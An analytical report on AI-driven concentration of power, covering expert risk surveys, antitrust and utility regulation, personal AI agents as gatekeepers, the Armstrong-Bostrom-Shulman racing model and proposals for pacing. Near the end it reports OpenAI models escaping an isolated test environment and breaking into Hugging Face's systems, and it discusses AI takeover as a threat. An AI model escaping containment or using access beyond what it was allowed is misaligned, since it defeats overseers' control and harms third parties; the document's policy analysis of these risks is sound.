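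How bad lasting concentration would be depends partly on who held power. 80,000 Hours puts a fair amount of weight on the common-sense view that a handful of people should not decide everyone's future. It also cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what small groups have done with unchecked power. People willing to seize power may have other bad traits, and even well-meaning rulers could make their moral mistakes permanent.

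Concentrated control might be less harmful because AI could make people very rich whoever governed, and because rulers who had nothing to fear would have less reason to repress anyone. 80,000 Hours finds these arguments plausible but not very convincing. People who depended on a ruler's generosity could do nothing if the ruler changed policy.

Davidson would rank AI-enabled coups second among the dangers of advanced AI, behind only a takeover by AI systems themselves. One reason is that many people want more power, but few want to kill everybody. However, Davidson had not thought in depth about how coups compare with terrorism.

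### How this differs from market concentration

Suppose ten firms sell AI services and each has 10% of sales. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 10 × 10², or 1,000. If two of the firms merged, the new firm would have 20% of sales and the index would rise by 200 points, to 1,200. US agencies would not presume that merger illegal.

One of the ten firms then builds a model far stronger than any on the market and keeps it for its own use. The model earns no revenue, so the index stays at 1,000. But the firm might be able to plan, write software and analyse its opponents' weaknesses with far fewer staff than anybody else. If the model were capable enough, three or four executives could direct work that used to need the agreement of thousands of employees.

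When a water company is the only supplier in its region, the market scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the highest possible concentration. Still, a regulator sets the company's prices, and its engineers can go on strike. Its control of the pipes may help it win favours from local politicians, but it can't use water to replace the officials who regulate it.

These examples are extreme. Training a frontier model costs so much that the firm with the strongest one will usually need large sales or rich investors. Market shares may therefore be some evidence of who could build such a model, though they do not show who has.

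Companies have also held political power without AI. Amodei mentions the East India Company and the large American firms of the late 19th-century Gilded Age. But the East India Company, which governed millions of people, depended on the obedience of hired soldiers. Many of them mutinied in 1857, and the British government took over the company's rule in India the following year. AI might remove this kind of dependence.

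### What a panel of experts expects

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

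Experts rated severity only for risks on which they said they had relevant knowledge, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a global collapse of democracy. An expert who put 20 points on each level would be giving the risk an average severity of 3.

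Power centralisation had an average severity of 3.47, just behind three risks that scored 3.49. On average, the experts gave it an 18.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. The 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8% reflects only the uncertainty in the panel's average opinion, and the true risk could lie outside it. With pragmatic and cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 11%. When the study asked everyone to choose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% chose power centralisation, which came second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

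The 18% covers more than the chance of an AI-enabled dictatorship, because the full category is "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" and its definition includes increased inequality. An expert who expected a few companies to take most of the profits, while elections carried on as normal, could reasonably have rated it as severe. Under the definition of catastrophe, a loss of $100 billion also counts the same as the end of democracy worldwide. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

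Some participants nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than other experts. Participants also had no historical record of AI-driven power concentration from which to estimate its frequency. The study is therefore better evidence of how widespread the concern is than of how likely the danger is. Evidently, far more experts took some version of the danger seriously than the few dozen people who were working on it. They were just as worried that developers and states would race one another to release unsafe systems, which was among the risks that scored 3.49.

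### Workers' share of income

If AI were already making workers dispensable, one might expect their share of the country's income to fall. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which cites the Commerce Department, reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

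This is weak evidence, mainly because workers' share of national income began falling long before modern AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) uses a measure that covers businesses outside farming, on which workers' share fell 12.5 percentage points, from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% at the start of 2026. The share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so at least nine of those points were lost more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports another measure, taken from a speech by the Federal Reserve's Barr, which stood at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001.

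Causes other than AI can explain much of the fall in US workers' share of GDP. *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) lists globalisation and weaker unions along with automation, which includes many machines that don't use AI. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco says that the surprising gains in US productivity so far predate AI. Phillips reports that workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly in the past five years, but that period also began before ChatGPT's release.

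Even if AI had caused a fall in workers' share of national income, that would not show that workers had lost the power to refuse. Engineers at power stations receive a tiny share of national income, yet they could bring a country to a halt. Nor can one tell from soldiers' pay whether a government could do without them. Better evidence would be a strike that failed because AI did the strikers' work, or a government department that carried on normally after most of its staff resigned in protest.

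### From concentration to catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that "Concentration alone does not establish catastrophe". Anyone who predicts catastrophe must explain how influence becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it would fail. Handing decisions to AI systems does not prove permanent disempowerment either, because people may keep the right to overrule the systems, replace them or change the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki add that spreading powerful capabilities widely is not automatically safe.

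This objection defeats any argument that goes straight from "three companies lead in AI" to "democracy will end". It is weaker against the arguments from Forethought and 80,000 Hours, which describe the steps in between. 80,000 Hours says there might still be a long path from seizing one institution to making all the important decisions about the future. Forethought also says correction might fail because the people who would normally resist are no longer needed. But this is a prediction about future AI systems, and no society has yet automated enough work to test it.

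A seizure of power through AI can be unlikely even if each step it requires is more likely than not. Suppose it requires four steps: a developer gains a large lead, a few people control its systems, they use those systems to seize power, and no one else can reverse the result. If each step has a 60% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has about a 13% chance (0.6⁴). Other routes to the same outcome would raise the total probability, but many share steps with this one, so their probabilities can't simply be added.

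80,000 Hours lists several reasons why power might remain distributed. AI may never become good enough at persuasion or research to give anyone a decisive advantage. Existing institutions may adapt, since voters, journalists and politicians all have power they want to keep. People who want to seize power may also fear that the AI systems would turn on them.

Supporters of early action can reply that waiting for proof is a poor strategy if the harm is irreversible. Forethought wants protections in place by the time AI can give meaningful help with a coup, since a leader who had already gained too much power could remove many of them. This is a good reason to take easy precautions but a less persuasive one for burdensome precautions, because people can imagine many irreversible disasters and cannot prepare fully for them all.

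### Whether warnings could provoke a scramble

Publicising the danger might make it worse. 80,000 Hours warns that discussion could give ambitious people ideas and strengthen opposition to safeguards among those who stand to gain from concentrated power. It could also lead a government that believed a company was about to seize power to try to take control first. The company might resist because it feared the same of the government, and both could honestly describe their actions as defensive.

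Because of this concern, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk of power concentration in mind for now but not work on it directly. For those who do work on it, it recommends less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". It also prefers work that a would-be ruler could not easily misuse, such as checking AI systems for secret loyalties, which helps almost everyone else. A detailed plan for seizing power could help someone trying to do so.

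Silence would not achieve much either. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both discussed the subject in public, so the people best placed to misuse advanced AI already know the general idea. The public and legislators are less likely to have thought about it, so they probably learn more from open discussion. This argument does not justify publishing operational detail, from which even well-informed people could learn something new.

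Forethought also suggests that publicity could calm a scramble for power. Powerful people who do not know which of them will come out ahead all have reason to support rules that protect the losers, and if they agree early enough, they can keep one another in check. Such an agreement is easiest to reach while the leading developers and governments are close in capability, because one that was already far ahead would have much less reason to sign.

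## The case that market power and corporate power already cover it

A company can get what it wants from a government without an automated army. It can pay for election campaigns, hire former officials, threaten to move jobs abroad, or run a service the government can't do without. Many competition lawyers and anti-monopoly campaigners therefore see AI as a familiar problem, in which a dominant firm uses its money and its hold over customers to get rules that protect it. On this view, governments already have the tools they need, and their usual mistake is using them too late.

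The AI Now Institute (2024) and other civil society groups blame decades of weak enforcement for a few firms' power over digital markets. They warn that hesitation would do even more harm with generative AI, because the industry was concentrated from the start. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), adapted from an address at the European Parliament, argues that the companies that grew large by controlling computing power, data and distribution are using the same resources to control AI.

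This position has a practical advantage because many of Forethought's scenarios depend on someone gaining exclusive access to the best systems. If competition authorities stopped any company from getting that far ahead, nobody would have to settle how likely a company is to attempt a coup.

### Two antitrust traditions

American antitrust law began partly as a defence against private rulers. In 1890 Senator John Sherman, for whom the main statute is named, told the Senate that a country that would not endure a king should not endure one over the production, transport and sale of necessities. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, thought giant corporations threatened self-government even if they treated their customers well. The fear that concentrated private power could lead to dictatorship also predates AI. Emanuel Celler, who co-sponsored the 1950 law that tightened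 merger control, argued that industrial monopolies had helped bring Hitler to power, though historians dispute how much they contributed.

Courts in this tradition blocked mergers that would draw little interest from regulators today. In 1966 the Supreme Court ruled against the merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had 7.5% of the area's grocery sales, because it wanted to halt a trend that was driving out small grocers. The merger raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by at most about 28 points (2 × 3.75 × 3.75, if the chains had equal shares). The present guidelines require a rise of more than 100.

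The legal scholar Robert Bork attacked such decisions in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). He argued that judges who protected small firms for their own sake made customers pay more, and that antitrust law should serve only consumer welfare. The Supreme Court adopted the phrase in 1979, and American courts came to ask mainly whether a merger or business practice would raise prices, reduce output or make products worse. If two firms merge, save $3 on each unit and cut the price by $1, the consumer-welfare test favours the merger. A follower of Brandeis would also ask whether the new firm could dictate terms to its suppliers or to Congress.

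Bork's test gives judges something they can measure and makes it harder for officials to punish a firm merely for being successful. Economists can also extend it beyond consumer prices. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, quotes Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, who find that market power in AI does "a double harm" by lowering the wages of displaced workers and raising the price of AI. But the test doesn't count political influence as harm, so by its standard the steep fall in the price of language models is a clear benefit no matter who controls them.

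The claim that capability concentration is a separate problem is therefore much stronger against the consumer-welfare test than against the older tradition. Brandeis would have accepted that a company with low prices can endanger a democracy. Some recent enforcers agree. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) reports that Jonathan Kanter, then head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said in 2024 that "competition is good for our democracy". But AI might allow a dominant company to do without the workers and officials on whom even Standard Oil depended.

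### Tools for acting early

Merger control can stop a dominant firm from buying a future rival, but only if an authority can review the deal. In September 2026 Nvidia announced it would buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face has annual revenue of only $150 million. According to Bologa, EU merger rules normally apply only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU, so the European Commission would not usually review the purchase. European regulators are nevertheless scrutinising Nvidia's pledge to keep the platform open to other companies' chips, and the US Justice Department is also making inquiries. Ten civil society organisations fear that Europe could exchange dependence on a few models for dependence on one company's chips.

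Investments can escape merger review too. Microsoft put $12 billion into OpenAI in three stages between 2019 and 2023 without a formal merger filing, because the deals gave it only a minority stake and no formal control. The competition economist Caffarra (2024) points out in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* that such an investor can see research early, steer it and keep its partner from becoming a serious rival. Caffarra suggests that where regulators find that an investment is effectively a merger, they should at least be able to make the firm deal with its rivals without discriminating.

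Access duties require a firm that controls an important service to open it to others on fair terms. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes such duties in advance on "gatekeepers", mostly very large platforms, so the European Commission doesn't have to prove an abuse first. On 8 December 2026 the Commission named Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers, although neither met the law's usual size thresholds. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations* that they have six months to make it easier for customers to switch, and that a breach can cost a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The two services and Google Cloud together hold more than 70% of the European cloud market. Open Markets Institute Europe's *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers* calls for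 an investigation of Google Cloud as well.

Separating business lines goes further. In 1906 the US Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, since a railroad that owned coal mines could overcharge rival mines or leave their coal waiting. An equivalent rule for AI might stop a cloud company from building models, or a developer from selling applications that compete with its customers' products. This would remove the motive to treat rivals badly, but it would also lose some of the savings from vertical integration.

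A ban on self-preferencing is milder, because it leaves the company whole but forbids it from favouring its own products over those of businesses that depend on it. In 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million for such conduct under the DMA. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a report from Vanderbilt University, recommends a similar rule for AI, modelled on net neutrality, which bars broadband companies from discriminating between websites. For example, OpenAI sells access to its models to companies whose applications compete with ChatGPT, and a neutrality rule would limit its ability to give ChatGPT an unfair advantage over those applications.

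Governments often prefer to subsidise new competitors, which provokes less opposition. *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) objects that public money for European data centres and start-ups does not change the incentives in a market that American firms already dominate. When a European start-up succeeds, much of the value flows to the American AI and cloud companies on which it relies.

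All these tools are slow, which is a serious weakness. In ordinary European enforcement, regulators must first show that a firm has significant market power and then that it has illegally impeded competition. Caffarra supports early scrutiny but notes that more than a decade of such effort, including several cases against Google, made little difference to the dominant platforms. In February 2024, Caffarra also noted that the DMA's duties did not yet cover any cloud provider. The Commission took almost three more years to change that, and in that time AI went from writing passable essays to proving famous theorems.

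### How a personal agent could become a gateway

In November 2026 the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly research and campaign group, applied this way of thinking to personal AI agents, which act on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. Its *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* warns that such agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents to the public since mid-2026.

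Colville (2026) explains in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that Google, Microsoft and Meta can connect their agents to their own email, calendars, search engines and operating systems, which people already use, and can promote the agents there. As users hand over more tasks and stop visiting individual apps and websites, shops, newspapers and public services have to reach them through the agent. If users also find it hard to switch agents, the agent's owner can start to set terms.

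A hypothetical hotel that receives 5% of its bookings through one company's agent can refuse to pay a 20% commission, but if the share were 60%, refusing might force it to close. Colville expects a dominant agent to charge excessive commissions, favour partners and advertisers, and use personal data to work out the most each customer would pay. It could also influence which political news people see. The agent's owner, or a government with power over the owner, might even be able to coerce people by controlling their access to essential services.

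The market for AI agents is already concentrated. In *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market in May 2026. Even if the three had equal shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be at least 3 × 28², or 2,352, well above the US merger threshold of 1,800. The authority also described agents turning from question-and-answer tools into platforms that users don't need to leave.

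The same figures raise a doubt about the mechanism. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owns a major phone operating system, so a company can evidently do well in agents without one. However, the French figure covers more than personal agents, and a newcomer that won could itself become a gatekeeper. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues that agents give challengers a major opportunity to replace today's platform companies without changing the structure of the platform economy.

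The Open Markets Institute proposes that shops and platforms admit AI agents on equal terms, just as incumbents had to connect competitors when the United States and Europe opened their telephone markets. Amazon, for instance, would have to admit every company's agents, not just its partners'. A neutral body would certify that agents were secure, so that platforms couldn't use safety as a pretext to exclude rivals. The agent companies would have to follow the same rules. *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a separate report by Sally Hubbard for the institute, says the law should ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent works for a corporation.

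The French authority similarly recommends that people be able to change agents without losing much information or functionality, according to Forkast. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* explains that a gatekeeper's operating system must already give rival agents the same access to hardware and software features as its own agent, and must generally let users uninstall that agent. In July 2026 the Commission applied the access rule to Android, requiring Google to open 11 features to competing AI services.

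This kind of access creates a security problem, because an assistant that rearranges a meeting may have to read someone's email and reply in their name. In *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, Bologa (2026) accepts that incumbents profit from making openness look dangerous, but argues that regulators must be prepared to find that a security objection is correct. A fair test would apply the same safeguards to the incumbent's assistant as to rivals' assistants.

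These remedies would give users more agents to choose from but might not increase the number of frontier developers. Ten companies could offer agents on the same phone and all rent their models from the same two suppliers.

### Private governance

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) connects market power to human rights through the idea of private governance. A company governs privately when its contracts and technical decisions settle socially important matters that the people affected can't easily negotiate. For example, an AI company's terms of service might determine what research a university may do with a model.

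According to Marciniak, the risk to human rights is greatest when four conditions coincide:

1. The service is important for taking part in economic or social life.
2. The provider is difficult to replace.
3. Its decisions are opaque.
4. People have no effective way to get those decisions reviewed.

A person might use an agent to pay the rent, book medical appointments and apply for benefits. If the company suspends the account without giving a reason or offering an appeal, and no other agent can connect to the same services, all four conditions hold, even if the agent was cheap and never made a mistake. If the suspended tool only wrote birthday poems, the first condition would fail, and the customer could buy a card instead.

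This framework does not treat size as wrong in itself, so it is less demanding of large companies than Brandeis was. But it covers harms that a price index does not measure, and counting the models on sale is not enough to apply it. Five models from five developers are less independent than they appear if they all run on one company's cloud.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds public authorities and does not turn every private business decision into a rights claim. Marciniak therefore argues that competition policy is necessary but not enough, and would add rights impact assessments, public research capacity, a say for workers and an enforceable right to review. The paper's selected examples, such as conflicts over electricity for data centres in Ireland and over water in Chile, illustrate how private decisions can burden other people, but they don't establish how often the four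 conditions occur together in AI.

### A model that nobody sells

The hardest case for competition law is a developer that keeps its strongest model for internal use. Merger control does not apply, because the developer has bought nothing. The Vanderbilt rule would apply only once the model served outside customers. The services for which the DMA can designate gatekeepers include cloud computing but not foundation models, the general-purpose models on which applications run.

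A court could in theory order the developer to share the model, but US law usually lets a company choose whom it deals with. In a 1998 case about newspaper delivery, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a dominant firm has to share a facility only if competitors cannot do without it and certain other conditions are met. The court relaxed this rule in 2025 for platforms that a firm has designed for others to use, such as Google's Android Auto. A model built only for the developer's own staff would probably still fall under the stricter rule.

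Sharing might also be the wrong remedy. For example, an order to supply Claude Mythos Preview to every competitor would have undone the head start that Project Glasswing gave to defenders against cyberattacks.

A company has market power when other people depend on it, and competition law helps by giving them alternatives. Forethought's worry is about a company that no longer depends on other people. Even if the statutes had no gaps, giving customers more choice would not make that company's executives need their staff. The four conditions for private governance have the same limitation, because they require a service that is important to people's lives, and a model that outsiders never use is not yet one.

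Supporters of early action can reasonably reply that an unreleased model still needs chips, data centres and money. If regulators had kept cloud services open and stopped large firms from absorbing their rivals, another developer would be more likely to have a comparable model, and its customers, including governments, could use it to resist. How much protection this gives depends on whether rivals can keep up once AI systems do much of the research.

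### Governments and chief executives

Competition law is poorly suited to restraining a government that controls AI. It applies mainly to businesses, and in 2004 the US Supreme Court held that it did not cover even the Postal Service, because it was part of the federal government. A president who merged the leading developers into one national project could ask Congress for an exemption or tell the antitrust agencies not to object.

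Anti-monopoly advocates reply that governments can control concentrated industries more easily. Open Markets Institute's *European Democracy Shield Consultation Contribution* warns that governments can use their power over large technology companies to censor speech and interfere in other countries. An official who wants every major AI system to suppress a story has to pressure three companies in a concentrated market, but thirty in a dispersed one. Having to pressure more companies is a real obstacle in peacetime, but a much smaller one in an emergency, when a government may be able to requisition computing power from all thirty.

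Public ownership would not obviously solve the problem either. Open Markets Institute's *Public Equity in AI?* (2026) calls proposals for government stakes in AI companies fundamentally unworkable. A government that earned dividends from a developer would have a financial reason to regulate it leniently and a new way to direct it.

Competition law is even less useful when power is concentrated inside a company. It generally treats a firm as one decision-maker, so whether a thousand employees can influence a decision or only the chief executive can makes no legal difference. Breaking up the firm would reduce what each chief executive controls, but each new company could be just as autocratic.

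Corporate and labour law fill part of this gap. German companies with more than 2,000 domestic employees must give half the seats on their supervisory boards to workers' representatives, which is a strong form of the participation Marciniak recommends. But this protection depends on the number of employees, so a company that replaced most of them with AI systems could fall below the threshold and no longer be bound by the requirement.

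### Regulating AI as a public utility

Public-utility regulation best addresses unreleased models, because a utility regulator can act without waiting for a sale, a merger or an abuse. It can inspect a company's records, set the terms on which the company serves customers and require approval before the company expands. Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration* would treat cloud computing as a utility with fair and non-discriminatory access. Caffarra considers "common carrier" rules, which oblige a company to serve all customers on equal terms, for foundation models, but expects this to be difficult. A legislature could go further and let a regulator inspect models that developers use only internally.

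Such a regulator would need some rules that utility regulators don't, because a developer, unlike a water company, should be able to turn away some customers, such as someone who wants help with a cyberattack. It would also need staff who understood the models, and developers pay such people far more than governments usually do.

Under utility regulation, governments often accept a monopoly in exchange for supervising it. AT&T ran most of the US telephone system under public regulation for much of the 20th century, until an antitrust case led to its break-up in 1984. A similar bargain with AI developers might keep prices fair and prevent discrimination, but very few developers would still control the most capable systems. It would also give the government much more influence over those systems. An independent commission would be a safer regulator than a ministry, as long as the head of government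 could not dismiss its members at will.

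## The case for fewer developers and common safety standards

If competition authorities keep AI markets open, more companies may build frontier models. Some researchers think this would make AI more dangerous. A developer that fears coming second has a reason to cut its safety tests short, and every extra rival makes coming second more likely. These researchers would accept a fairly concentrated industry as long as its developers were careful.

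### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical version of this argument. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

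A team that drops every safety precaution adds one point to its score. How much this helps depends on µ, the top of the capability range. The extra point matters little if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but a great deal if they range from 0 to 0.5.

Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

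Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows anyone's capability, even its own. Each wins half the time. If one team drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.8 to that team and a loss is worth nothing, so the higher chance of winning adds 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 to its expected payoff. The drop also adds a one-percentage-point risk of disaster to the half of races the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

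The cut in safety benefits the team that makes it, and the other team has the same reason to make one. Both stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain from a further cut equals the loss and neither can do better by changing its safety alone (a Nash equilibrium). The winner now causes a disaster half the time, and the expected value of the race to each team has fallen from 0.4 to 0.25.

With n teams, the equilibrium safety level in this case is s = µ/(en), capped at 1, which is complete safety. If µ = e, five teams would each choose 0.2, giving an 80% chance of disaster. Each team wins only a fifth of the time, so it loses less by making its own victories riskier, while the benefit of each cut in safety stays the same.

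The formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 1:

| What teams know about capability | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest always wins, but it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by a parameter, e. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, its safety level is only 0.3.

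Fewer teams are usually safer too, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. In that case, at µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the strongest of five is rarely weak. Lower enmity helps in every case. If e were 0.5 in the first example, both teams would choose complete safety.

### What the model assumes

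In this model, the first powerful AI decides everything. The team that finishes second gains nothing, and there are no small accidents that might teach the teams to be more careful. In practice, several developers have released AI systems of similar strength within months of one another, and most customers can wait for the second. The model fits reality better if the first developer to automate its research can gain a permanent lead.

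In the model, safety is also purely a disadvantage for developers. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the LessWrong forum, suggests that developers may have to make a system safe in some respects for it to work at all. For example, an agent that deletes its user's files is unsafe and hard to sell. The discussion also raises the possibility of adding a government regulator to the model, which has none.

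Developers do sometimes slow down when rivals are close. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its parameters against theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the model, a leader that knew its rivals were this close would have cut safety. But this is one delay, reported by a company that benefits from looking careful. The model gives a good reason to worry about racing, but its percentages are not forecasts.

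### Merging teams or binding them

Some people conclude from the model that governments should merge the teams. Armstrong and colleagues consider encouraging mergers the most useful way to reduce the number of teams, but they also mention agreements that would let separate teams be more careful than competition allows. This is the idea behind common standards, which are technical and safety rules that several developers agree or are required to follow.

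In the model, a good safety standard can reduce the risk of disaster more than a partial merger can. With µ = 1, e = 1 and no information, merging five teams into two reduces the risk from 80% to 50%. A rule that held all five to a safety level of 0.9 would reduce it to 10%. But someone would have to enforce the rule, and nobody can measure the safety of a real AI project as a number between 0 and 1.

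A safety rule that binds only some teams can lower the risk of disaster but put those teams at a disadvantage. Suppose a law holds one of two teams to a safety level of 0.9 and leaves the other free. The free team does best at about 0.75, since its rival no longer keeps cutting safety. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 20%, but the team that obeys the law now wins only 36% of the time. American developers complain of a similar disadvantage when they say that regulation at home would help China.

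In the model, merging all the teams into one would end the race and reduce the risk to zero, because a lone team gains nothing by skimping on safety. A real monopolist could still be careless, or could hurry because a president wanted results before an election.

### A single Western project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan-style programme, which made centralisation a practical question. The following month, *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examined what would change if one project replaced several. Forethought, which published the analysis, labels it a rough research note.

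A single project might end the race between Western companies, but its effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling computing power might speed up American development and widen the lead, which would leave more time for caution. If the United States were 12 months ahead, it could spend six months on extra tests and still be six months ahead. But if China responded to the merger with a much larger programme and cut the lead to four months, the same tests would put the United States behind. Bureaucracy might also slow a merged project from the start, as might having fewer teams trying out ideas.

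Centralisation has a mixed effect on security too. One project would have fewer buildings and networks to defend than five. But it would hold everyone's best ideas in one place, which would give a foreign intelligence service more reason to steal them.

Power concentration was the deciding factor for Hadshar and Davidson. Without competitors pushing it to release its best models, a sole project could keep them for itself and sell weaker ones at a high price. Forethought summarises their conclusion as a tentative guess that centralising would be bad for this reason. The two researchers are very uncertain, and would rather improve whichever arrangement emerges than push for or against a merger. For example, better security and clear limits on who can give orders would be useful whether there were one project or five.

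Another argument for fewer projects, which applies even without racing, is that each project is a separate chance to build an AI system that escapes human control. If each of five independent projects had a 5% chance of building one, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). This calculation probably exaggerates the benefit of merging, because developers use similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes. An early failure at one company could also warn the others.

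A compromise would give one closely supervised project the sole right to pre-train the largest models. Private companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them. This would stop companies from racing to pre-train ever larger models, and it would keep the project from charging monopoly prices or deciding how people used the technology. The compromise would work less well if companies could greatly improve the models after pre-training, since they would then race to do that instead.

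Several countries could also share a project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively describes this as feasible and desirable, and includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* discusses how, after a large enough burst of AI progress, the first project to succeed could become a world government in practice. The treaty's clauses about voting shares and who may dismiss the director would then serve as that government's constitution.

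### Takeover, war and misuse

Even 80,000 Hours, which treats extreme power concentration as a grave danger, acknowledges that concentration could reduce other risks. With fewer developers racing, AI systems might be less likely to take over. A dominant power might deter wars. And fewer people might be able to misuse dangerous capabilities, for example to make a biological weapon.

The most plausible benefit of having fewer developers is less misuse, but that does not require having only one. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview while it still had strong competitors. Reducing misuse depends mainly on every developer with a dangerous model restricting access to it, which a common standard could require.

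The argument about war assumes that one country can become dominant peacefully, but a government that expected a rival's AI lead to become permanent might attack the rival's data centres while it still could. As for AI takeover, a sole developer could take more time over safety, but there would be no independent AI systems of similar strength to help detect or resist a system that had gone wrong.

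In the racing model, the merger that improves safety most is the last one, which also leaves the remaining team without a competitor. With µ = 1, e = 1 and no information, going from thirty teams to five reduces the chance of disaster only from 97% to 80%, while going from two to one reduces it from 50% to zero. Anyone concerned about both disaster and concentration therefore has a strong reason to prefer common standards, if developers can be made to follow them.

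### Employees and Amodei call for pacing

In 2026, people inside the leading companies began to ask for pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capability increases so that safety work can keep up. They did so partly because in July OpenAI models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but did not ask any company to slow down yet and left open who would decide when to use the tools. Experts told Nolan that a company slowing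 down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, so a neutral, government-backed body should verify any slowdown.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and said that companies must slow down, for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and Amodei feared that progress could outpace people's ability to control it. After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei also worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

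Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models give researchers plenty to study, and an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
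2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies. Under the voluntary version, the developer still makes the decisions, and evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models, verify that it keeps its promises. In the second step, the companies would decide together, but they would need government support because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. In the third, governments would decide, though Amodei admits that verifying compliance would be hard.

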